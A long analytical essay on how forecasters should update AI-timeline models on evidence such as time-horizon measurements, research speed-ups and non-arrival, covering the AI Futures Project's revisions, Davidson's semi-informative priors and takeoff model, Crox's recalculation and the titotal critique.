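Measurement errors partly cancel as readings accumulate. Model error usually doesn't, because a curve that is too low this month will probably be too low next month. Leaving out model error can produce far too much confidence. Suppose fast growth means 4 doublings in a year, slow growth means 3, and the average of several readings is exactly 4. Each reading has an independent error of one doubling, and all the readings share a model error of 0.5 doublings.

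| Readings | Ratio without model error | Ratio with model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 270,000 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 7.4 |

With the model-error term included, the likelihood ratio for fast over slow growth cannot exceed 7.4, however many readings are taken. Past forecast misses are the best guide to the size of the term. For example, Epoch AI's capability trend missed GPT-5 by 12 points, which suggests that assuming small model errors is too optimistic over a year or so.

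It is often impossible to tell from the data whether the model is wrong or a parameter has changed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered why horizons had grown faster since 2024. He leaned towards a temporary cause, the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, over the theory that horizons were starting to accelerate towards infinity. In effect, he attributed part of the recent growth to model error and expected the old rate to return. Someone who attributed it all to a shorter doubling time would have made a much larger update from the same scores.

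### Data, judgement and equations in practice

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed sequence of timeline updates. Until November 2026, its forecasters looked at the evidence, revised the parameters by hand and reran the model, sometimes with new equations, rather than conditioning on data in this formal sense.

| Update | New data | New judgements | New equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
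| December 2025 | Slower growth in 80% horizons | Slower growth in computation and staff | Diminishing returns, experiment computation, less early help from AI | About 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Revised METR suite, three new AI systems | Shorter doubling time, lower requirement for automated coding | No major change | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Surveys of coding uplift, revenue | Small changes to the pace of AI's research skill | Uplift and revenue anchors, a training step for new software | Slightly earlier |

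The December row compares two models of when AI will become a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's median parameters, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about three of these five years to new equations, one to slower projected growth in computation and staff, and one to other parameter changes. Of that last year, 0.6 years came from 80% horizons having grown more slowly than the old parameters implied, so new data explain roughly an eighth of the shift. This may be an overestimate, because the calculation left out Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability.

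In April the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder went from early 2032 to mid 2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. Data played a larger part this time, but the forecasters used their judgement to decide how much the data should change their estimates. AI Futures Project lists the same new results as a reason both men shortened their doubling times, yet Kokotajlo chose 4 months and Lifland chose 4.5.

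Kokotajlo's lower requirement accounts for about half a year of the year and a half by which his median moved. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, at 4 months each. Opus 4.6 prompted the cut, and its horizon also fed into his estimate of the doubling time. His impression of how useful the model is at work is surely correlated with its test score, and adjusting the requirement by hand includes no step to correct for that. Using both isn't necessarily double counting, though, since an AI system can be more useful at work than its test score suggests.

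*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, mostly changed the model's equations and hardly moved the forecasts. It also corrected a subtle double count. The model had been calibrated as if people alone had produced today's growth, and then added AI's help on top. This made the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder too early as AI began to speed up research noticeably. The August update also specified that the forecast dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had left unclear whether they allowed for one. Differences between the April and August forecasts may therefore reflect this clarification as well as changes in the forecasters' beliefs.

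Some inputs didn't change. Halstead noted that the model's projections of computation and staff dated from December, and that he had since become more optimistic about spending on AI.

### Scaling a scenario's dates

The group also has a method that needs no simulation. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with many checkable numbers, in which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 0.5 means that something has advanced half as fast as the scenario said. Dates then stretch accordingly:

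scaled date = April 2025 + months from April 2025 in the scenario / pace

Coding automation comes 21 months into the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. The group's August range of 70% to 90% gives dates between March and October 2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives early 2028.

The method usefully forces forecasters to write down numbers before they know the answers, and it draws on many kinds of evidence. But combining that evidence takes a lot of judgement. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a correct run of the group's old model, but at 66% of the pace in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The pace for AI's contribution to software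 research looked low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of that contribution at the scenario's starting point.

Using a single multiplier also assumes that progress will keep being slowed by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computation and staff to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, simple scaling put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid 2029. Allowing for slower growth put it between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

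Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the scaled date alone, because the scenario is one history with no probabilities attached. One would need to know how often a pace of 75% occurs in early-arrival runs and in late ones. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight, moving his date one month earlier because of it. The method's agreement with the three anchors in his model is weak support, because both use time horizons, revenue and AI's contribution to research, or closely related measures.

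### Reweighting to a personal distribution

In August, Halstead instead used weights to carry a change in one forecast over to another. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he considered too confident. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80%, then reweighted the runs to match so that his forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would reflect the change.

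With only those two dates, and taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, the weights are simple:

| Automated Coder arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Each weight is Halstead's probability divided by the model's. The effective sample size is still about 90% of the number of runs, so the adjustment reduces precision only slightly.

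These weights express an opinion about arrival dates and contain no likelihoods. AI Futures Project gives Halstead's reasons, which include unknown factors that usually cause delays. Within each row of the table, the relationship between the Automated Coder and later milestones stays as the model had it, so the method is only as good as that relationship. (Halstead also changed the later milestones directly. He capped the length of some runs' final stretch, for instance, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.)

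A forecaster who rejects a model's arrival dates can still use the same method to get a likelihood ratio from it. They reweight the runs to match their own arrival distribution, then use those weights to compute the average probability of the observation in early runs and in late runs. If their distribution already accounts for the observation, they will count it twice.

### The November filter

The update of 10 November 2026 came closest to conditioning a full timeline model on data. Lifland and colleagues used approximate Bayesian computation, keeping only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They did not change the equations or parameter distributions, so the filtered result shows the effect of the observation alone. Their final forecasts also drew on simpler extrapolations, and every author expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One of these extrapolations extended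 the recent growth in AI's research skill linearly and gave July or September 2027, several months after the filter's median of February.

How firmly the runs should be held to 1.7 depends on how uncertain that figure is. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, adds that METR's estimate of growth in test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. It also stresses that AI's 80% share of the acceleration was explicitly a guess.

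Full weighting would account for that uncertainty and could change the answer considerably. Suppose the runs have a median speed-up of 1.2 and a lognormal spread that puts about 4% of them above 1.7. If we hold AI's share at 80% and read METR's range as a 90% interval, the measurement error is about as large as the spread of the runs. The weighted runs then centre on about 1.4, halfway between 1.2 and 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. A filter that keeps only runs close to 1.7 would produce earlier dates.

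The compromise is right only for someone who trusts the model's starting distribution. Anyone who doubts that distribution could add a model-error term, which would give the data more weight relative to the old parameters.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the observation itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the computation used for experiments. In a model Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is 31% of a twofold acceleration, while METR guesses that all causes other than AI account for about 20%. Tadepalli also thinks a company whose researchers were becoming more productive would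 want to give them more computation, which makes faster growth in experimental computation quite a likely explanation.

Given this objection, it may be better to condition on the total acceleration, which METR measured more directly, and use the runs to estimate how much of it came from AI and how much from computation. This works only if the amount of computation used for experiments varies between runs.

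Tadepalli also cites data that point the other way. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to people working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The survey compares new AI with slightly older AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It still belongs in the record, with an observation model that accounts for this baseline, because a forecaster who conditions only on the results that made news will overstate the change.

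Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, thinks many people were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. A forecaster who reweighted the runs after every result would have moved in smaller steps, and METR's report would have changed their forecast less.

Nobody seems to have published a timeline model conditioned on the full record of progress. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, updates arrival probabilities every year by Bayes' rule, but only on the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived, and leaves learning from breakthroughs as a possible extension. The AI Futures Model already generates most of the necessary quantities for each run. It would also need a likelihood for each kind of measurement, with shared errors and a term for model error, and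 starting parameters chosen without using the data. The August parameters wouldn't be suitable for updating on METR's November report, which covers progress since October 2025, because the forecasters had already used some of that progress to choose them.

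## Why early observations say more about input growth than about the compute threshold

Conditioning a timeline model on years of data can greatly reduce uncertainty about the growth rate while leaving the distribution of the compute threshold unchanged. This happens whenever growth and the threshold are independent in the prior and every observation depends only on growth.

### Why growth data leave the threshold unchanged

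Write g for the growth rate, T for the threshold and x for the observation. If g and T are independent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(g, T | x) = P(x | g, T) × P(g) × P(T) / P(x)

When x depends only on growth, P(x | g, T) is just P(x | g), and the right-hand side splits in two:

P(g, T | x) = [P(x | g) × P(g) / P(x)] × P(T) = P(g | x) × P(T)

The threshold keeps its prior distribution, P(T), and stays independent of growth, so the same argument applies to each later observation.

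For example, suppose input growth is either fast or slow and the compute threshold is either low or high, with a 25% probability for each combination. AI arrives early only if growth is fast and the threshold is low. A test score that is four times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth raises the two fast combinations to 40% each and lowers the two slow ones to 10% each. The probability of early arrival therefore rises from 25% to 40%, but the probability of a low threshold stays at 50%.

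Compute-threshold models come close to assuming that early observations are more informative about input growth than about the threshold. In Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds, better software doesn't change the effective compute needed for AGI. A surprise about software therefore changes the estimate of how fast developers are approaching the threshold, but doesn't show how much effective compute AGI needs.

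The two-parameter model behind the Mythos Preview ratio shows the effect of this limitation. In that model, the number of doublings still needed serves as the threshold. A reader can change its log spread, originally 0.35, in the program's line for N. The last column gives the ratio for someone certain that horizons double every three months.

| Log spread of doublings needed | Middle two-thirds of runs | Chance of the observation, early runs | Chance, late runs | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with a known 3-month doubling time |
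|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly 9 | 25.6% | 8.0% | 3.2 | Infinite |
| 0.35 | 6.3 to 12.8 | 23.2% | 10.4% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 to 18.1 | 20.9% | 12.7% | 1.65 | 3.3 |

The rows differ only in how uncertain the forecaster is about the target. METR's measurement and its overall probability of 16.8% are the same in each. With a spread of 0.7, knowing for certain that the doubling time is very fast gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3, about the same as one noisy score gives a forecaster who knows that exactly nine doublings remain. Past a certain point, the forecaster would gain more by working out what level of AI is required than by measuring growth more precisely.

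### What non-arrival rules out

The proof fails for any observation that depends on the threshold itself, such as the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived so far. If developers have trained a system with a given amount of effective compute and it isn't transformative, the threshold must be higher than that amount.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, so the median is 6. Four years pass without arrival. The table shows the result for three growth rates.

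| Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Chance of no arrival in four years | Thresholds still possible | New median | Time left to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 2 to 12 | 7 | 10 years |
| 1 | 67% | 4 to 12 | 8 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 50% | 6 to 12 | 9 | 2 years |

Faster growth raises the estimate of the threshold, because developers have tried more levels of compute without success, but it still brings arrival closer. With growth of one order of magnitude a year, four years without arrival lower the chance of arrival within eight years of the start from 67% to 50%. Half of the model's runs that arrive within eight years have no arrival in the first four, compared with all of the runs that arrive later, so non-arrival has a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

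Non-arrival also removes the independence between input growth and the compute threshold that the proof relied on. After four years without arrival, the remaining fast-growth runs have fairly high thresholds, while the slow-growth runs can have almost any threshold. A test score that indicates fast growth will then raise the estimated threshold too.

The effect of conditioning on advanced AI not having arrived by the observation date depends on the model's prior probability that it would have arrived by then. In the Mythos Preview model, advanced AI arrives before the April 2026 observation in only about one run in a million, so this conditioning changes almost nothing.

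### Semi-informative priors

The simplest forecast of this kind uses almost only the fact that AGI has not yet arrived. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and had heard only how much effort went into the field and that AGI did not yet exist.

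Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook answer to such problems, starts with a 50% chance on the first trial. That would have meant a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/m. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

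1 / (m + n/v)

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1/100. A hundred failures lower it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

Davidson's central estimate for m is 300, with v = 1. He chose it by comparing AGI with other hard projects, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 of those, with a median completion time of 75 years, and considers the whole exercise weak evidence. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next k trials simplifies to

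k / (m + n + k − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%. With no failures, it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. More than six decades without AGI had lowered the forecast by about a sixth, and the six years since then have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. Anyone whose estimate was far below 5% must have started out thinking that AGI would take many centuries.

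(Epoch AI's summary gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the chance by 2036 which follows from 1/300.)

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest AI system, instead of a year, so a tenfold increase counts as 231 trials. This turns the method into a compute-threshold model without any biology. It spreads the threshold over a wide range and rules out each level as developers pass it. Its central estimate for 2036 was 15%, because he expected computation to grow quickly.

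His overall figure of 8% combines several such rules, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. Each rule then gains or loses weight depending on the probability it gave to the failures. The yearly rule gives 64 failures a probability of 82%, so if it were the only alternative to impossibility, the weight on impossibility would rise from 10% to 12%.

Davidson says the method's main weakness is that it leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Its forecasts for the next few years are therefore too high when existing systems are plainly far from AGI and, by the same reasoning, too low when they are close.

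### When growth and the threshold are linked

The independence assumption can also be wrong from the start, as it is in Davidson's takeoff speeds model. In that model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate 6% of economic tasks, and spending accelerates. A run with a low threshold reaches 6% sooner, so its spending also accelerates sooner, which makes a surge in spending evidence for a low threshold. This holds only to the extent that investors are reacting to work AI can actually do, because a boom based on hope could happen at any threshold.

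The link can also run the other way. Perhaps time horizons have grown quickly because developers concentrate on tasks that a program can check. In that case, a given horizon is weaker evidence of ability on messier work, and advanced AI requires more doublings than the forecaster assumed.

The next table shows results from the Mythos Preview model with an added correlation between the logarithm of the doubling time and the logarithm of the number of doublings needed. A positive correlation means that faster growth tends to go with fewer doublings needed. The last column gives the updated geometric mean of the number of doublings needed.

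| Correlation | Likelihood ratio | Doublings needed, after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

These changes are moderate, given that the correlation is fairly strong. We can't estimate the correlation from the historical record, because we have only one history and haven't yet observed its threshold. A forecaster who includes a correlation should be able to explain the mechanism behind it, and should check that they didn't come up with it only after seeing the data.

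### Reading the threshold from partial automation

A forecaster who knows what share of the work AI can already do, and how that share rises with effective compute, can estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of it. Davidson's model estimates how the share rises by interpolating between the effective compute requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains.

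John Crox applied this idea in his 2025 recalculation of the model. Astral Codex Ten took its comparison of forecast and measured growth from that recalculation. Crox changed two things and ran the model with each change alone and with both.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in inputs | Late 2034 |
| 2.5% of AI research tasks already automated | 2032 |
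| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's first change was to use Epoch AI's growth estimates, which put growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year. For software, he set research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year. In the model, each doubling of inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3, each year.

He puts growth under the original settings at about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Alexander gives 3.6-fold. The lower figure can be reconstructed from the model's inputs. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows 55%, so physical computation grows 1.9-fold. Software multiplies that by about 1.24, and slowly improving chips account for most of the rest. Alexander's figure matches the measured growth in physical computation, possibly because he took it from the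 wrong column. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 25 years at the lower rate and 18 years at the higher one.

The second change is to the threshold. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and settled on 2.5%. His evidence included METR's research engineering tests, on which such systems scored about as well as people who had worked for four hours, but nobody had measured the share itself. He estimated that these systems had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, using prices to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it. With six orders of magnitude of effective compute between 1% and 100% automation, full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, down from 10³⁶ in the original model.

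Lowering the threshold brings full automation forward by eight years at the old growth rate but by only six at the new one, because developers then cross each order of magnitude faster. Together, the two shifts therefore bring it forward by less than the sum of their separate effects.

### How much rests on the six orders of magnitude

The model's code fixes the shape of the curve. With Davidson's central settings, 50% automation lies 2.3 orders of magnitude below full automation, 20% lies 4 below, 10% lies 4.9 below and 5% lies 5.4 below. Automation begins 6 orders below. (Crox treats this starting point as 1%.)

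Automated shares of up to 5% therefore all fall within the first 0.6 orders of magnitude of the curve. If a system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can automate any research, the curve puts the threshold at 10³³ FLOP or less, which accounts for three of the 3.7 orders of magnitude by which Crox lowered it. Nearly all of the update comes from the assumed length of the curve, and it makes little difference to the update whether the true share was 1%, 2.5% or 5%.

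The following table holds the 2.5% and the 10²⁷ FLOP fixed and stretches or shrinks the curve in proportion. The dates are approximate because they use the original growth rate and scale Crox's result, in which lowering the threshold by 3.7 orders of magnitude brought the date forward by eight years.

| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Implied threshold (FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
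| 4 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2028 |
| 6 | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| 8 | 10³⁴ | 2036 |
| 10 | 7 × 10³⁵ | 2040 |
| 12 | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2043 |

The second shift disappears if the full curve spans ten orders of magnitude, and the same observation moves the forecast later if it spans twelve. None of these rows is far-fetched, because Davidson's range of one to eight orders of magnitude for the stretch from 20% to 100% corresponds to 1.5 to 12 for the full curve.

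If AI automates a little research at 10²⁷ FLOP, we can't tell from that one observation whether the threshold is low or whether the first few per cent are easy and the rest is very hard. The code makes these explanations difficult to separate because it always makes the stretch below 20% half as long as the stretch above it. So raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold while holding the 20% level fixed makes AI reach 6% automation about two and a half years *earlier*. There is no reason to expect that in the real world, because easy tasks wouldn't become easier if the hardest ones turned out to need enormous amounts of trial-and-error training.

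A second measurement would help if it were precise enough. If the curve has the assumed shape, going from 5% to 10% takes about 0.6 orders of magnitude when four orders separate 20% from 100%, and about 1.1 when eight do. An estimate that could be anywhere between 1% and 10% is much too rough to distinguish these cases. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. Changes that large would be enough to test the curve, provided people can agree on how to count tasks.

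The likelihood should include the uncertainty about the curve. For example, the distance from 2.5% to full automation can be modelled as a bell curve centred on 5.3 orders of magnitude. A threshold of 10³² FLOP requires a distance of 5 orders, while a threshold of 10³⁶ FLOP requires 9.

| Standard deviation of the distance | Ratio for 10³² against 10³⁶ |
|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 900 |
| 2.5 | 3 |
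| 5 | 1.3 |

A standard deviation of 2.5 is close to Davidson's range, so the evidence for the lower threshold is modest. Data on input growth alone would give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Crox replaced the old threshold with the new one instead of combining the two. If the original estimate of 10³⁶ has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude (an assumed figure) and the estimate from automation has one of 2.5, the combined estimate is about 2 × 10³³. With the original growth rate, that gives full automation in about 2034, two years later than his figure.

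Coding uplift can locate the Automated Coder in the same way. Its endpoint is better defined than that of time horizons, but we still have to assume a path from current uplift to that endpoint. Exponential growth in uplift minus one is as much a guess as Davidson's curve.

This also helps explain why the November filter changed the AI Futures Model's results so much. In that model, AI speeds up research substantially only when a run is close to the Automated Coder, so filtering on a 1.7-fold speed-up favours runs with a low requirement as well as fast growth. In a model where the time horizon depends only on the doubling time, filtering on a 16-hour horizon can't favour a low requirement. But the inference from the speed-up holds only if AI caused it. If Tadepalli is right that faster growth in experimental computation explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR assumed, the part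 it explains is evidence about inputs, and the requirement could be further away than the filtered runs suggest.

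## How far the ratio moves when the model changes

The likelihood ratio of 2.2 for Claude Mythos Preview depends on chosen numbers, such as a median doubling time of 5 months, and on a chosen equation, in which every doubling takes equally long. A simulation can include uncertainty about the numbers, called parameter uncertainty, by drawing them from distributions. However many draws it takes, it still leaves out uncertainty about model structure, which is doubt about the equation itself, because every draw uses the same equation.

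### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to change one input, hold the others fixed and rerun the model. The table shows the results for the Mythos Preview example. As before, the observation is a measured horizon of at least 16 hours after 4.4 months, and early arrival means arrival within 45 months.

| Change | Chance of the observation, all runs | Share of runs that are early | Likelihood ratio |
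|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Median doubling time of 3.5 months | 33% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Median doubling time of 7 months | 8.7% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Median of 6 doublings needed | 16.8% | 79% | 2.5 |
| Median of 13 doublings needed | 16.8% | 23% | 2.3 |
| Log spread of doubling time 0.2 instead of 0.35 | 14% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Log spread of doubling time 0.5 | 21% | 50% | 3.5 |

Raising the median doubling time from 5 months to 7 halves both the probability of the observation and the share of early runs. The ratio stays about the same because the probability falls by similar proportions within each group, from 23.2% to 14.6% in early runs and from 10.4% to 6.7% in late ones.

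The observation is also evidence about which median is right. It is 1.9 times as likely (16.8/8.7) with a median of 5 months as with 7, so it is about as strong evidence for the 5-month setting over the 7-month one as it is for distinguishing early arrival from late. A forecaster who gave each setting a 50% chance should lower the 7-month setting to 34%.

The ratio depends far more on the spread of the doubling time than on its median. With a log spread of 0.2, two-thirds of runs have a doubling time between 4.1 and 6.1 months. Early and late runs then differ mostly in how many doublings they need, which forecasters can't learn from a horizon measurement. With a spread of 0.5, the range is 3.0 to 8.2 months, and a fast reading is much more informative. So two forecasters with the same best guess about growth can get ratios of 1.4 and 3.5 from the same result, and the less certain one should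 update more.

### Shares of the variance

Changing one input at a time has two weaknesses. The result depends on the size of the change, and the method can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The AI Futures Model has a strong interaction of this kind. In April 2026, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's median parameters and replaced them with his own, as he described in a comment for the AI Futures Project. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the Automated Coder milestone from June to October 2028. Raising the required 80% time horizon from 1 year to 125 then moved it to December 2029. A 125-fold longer horizon takes about seven more doublings, or about 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but it added only 14 months in the model. A higher target adds less delay there because successive doublings get easier and AI speeds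 up research.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies every input at once and asks how much of the spread in the output each one accounts for:

share due to input X = variance of (average output at each value of X) / total variance of the output

To calculate the share of the output's variance due to X alone, one fixes X at some value, averages the output over many draws of the other inputs, repeats this for other values of X, and takes the variance of those averages. Any variance left after adding up the inputs' separate shares comes from interactions between them.

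In the Mythos Preview example, the shares depend heavily on which output one analyses:

| Source | Share of variance in arrival time | Share of variance in measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 47% | 19% |
| Doublings needed | 47% | 0% |
| Interaction of the two | 6% | 0% |
| Measurement error | 0% | 81% |

Only the doubling time affects both the arrival date and the likelihood ratio. A sensitivity analysis of the arrival date alone would rank the number of doublings needed as equally important and would leave out the measurement error. Most published analyses cover only the arrival date.

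METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) plots the median date of 99% automation against each parameter in turn, while drawing the others at random. The two parameters that affect the date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient software must become to automate more of the work. Neither alone pushes the median past 2036 at plausible values, but high values of both together would. The split between labour and computation in research hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly in the model.

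Two parameter changes can lead to almost the same arrival date but give an observation very different probabilities. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, one user made later doublings barely easier than earlier ones, which put the Automated Coder in January 2040. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead put it in December 2039. In the Mythos Preview example, the observation has a 4% chance under a 9.5-month doubling time and a 10% chance under a 5.5-month one, which is close to what the AI Futures Project assumed that December. The observation therefore favours the first change over the second by about 2.5 to 1, although their arrival dates are only a month apart.

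### Three growth curves, one observation

To show the effect of structure, the three models here use the same distributions for the doubling time and the doublings needed, and differ only in the curve. Under constant growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under accelerating growth, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, in line with the AI Futures Project's median assumption. Under compute-limited growth, the doubling time is constant for 24 months and then becomes twice as long, because growth in computation has halved.

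| | Constant | Accelerating | Compute-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 45 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| Share of runs that are early | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| Chance of the observation, all runs | 16.8% | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Chance in early runs | 23.2% | 20.0% | 27.6% |
| Chance in late runs | 10.4% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| Likelihood ratio, cut-off at 45 months | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Likelihood ratio, cut-off at the curve's own median | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

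The slowdown delays arrival by almost two years in the median run without changing the ratio. It delays slow runs more than fast ones but leaves them in the same order. A run arrives within 45 months under compute-limited growth if and only if it would have arrived within 34.5 months under constant growth. The new curve therefore only moves the cut-off, and this ratio isn't sensitive to the cut-off. If the size of the slowdown varied between runs, their order would change and the ratio would fall, for the same reason that it falls when the number of doublings needed varies more.

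Acceleration changes the order in which the runs arrive. When each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, all future doublings together take 12.5 times as long as the first. A run whose first doubling takes less than 3.6 months therefore arrives within 45 months, however many doublings it needs. Arrival depends less on the required number of doublings and more on the growth rate, so a measurement of growth becomes stronger evidence about arrival.

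The observation barely helps distinguish the three curves. Its probability is about 17% under each, because they hardly differ in the first 4.4 months. With a first doubling of 5 months, the accelerating curve is ahead of the constant one by 0.16 doublings after a year and by a full doubling after two. METR's measurement error for a single comparison was about 0.7 doublings, so even two years of data would distinguish the curves only weakly, and even less so if the initial doubling time is also uncertain.

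### The dispute over accelerating growth

The choice between constant and accelerating growth was central to an argument in 2025. The AI Futures Project had published a timelines model alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. In June, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, examined the model's equations and code and objected to its structure more than to its parameter values.

In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. One reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder. Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data on 11 AI systems. Both curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had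 gone to infinity and the other had reached a few months. Titotal thinks the data are too sparse to support anything more elaborate than METR's plain exponential.

Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI assistance in 2022 had made research slower than it would have been without AI.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The backwards result came from a bug. The code interpolated the research speed-up itself, from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing this bug alone made the median nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut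 the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The group replied that a much shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right. This is a fair reply, but it also means that anyone running the model should sample the two values jointly. A one-at-a-time analysis, which would change the starting horizon while holding the doubling time fixed, tests a combination that the theory rules out.

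The group conceded that many curves fit the past data and that the apparent speed-up since 2024 was weak evidence. It rested its case for acceleration on two conceptual arguments:

1. If developers can build an AI with an infinite time horizon using a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

2. Long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two.

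Titotal found the consequences hard to believe, because with the median parameters the horizon would at one point rise from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for new computation, data or staff to make much difference. The first argument shows that acceleration has to begin somewhere if such an AI is possible, but not where. Lifland's intuition was that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. His estimates of relative difficulty implied that each doubling takes 7% less effective compute than the one before between horizons of hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. A single percentage can't match both, and he chose a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly. If he is right about where acceleration begins to matter, a measured horizon of 16 hours is too short to test for it.

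The same parameter still dominated the model's December 2025 successor, where a value of 1 means that every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute and a value below 1 means that doublings get easier. When a reader set it to 1, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved to 2042. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, the same change gives 2035, and METR's note on its simpler model reports a swing from 2028 to 2049. Part of the difference is probably due to acceleration mattering more when the target is far away. In the example with three curves, acceleration brings arrival forward by one year when nine doublings remain and by almost three years when sixteen do.

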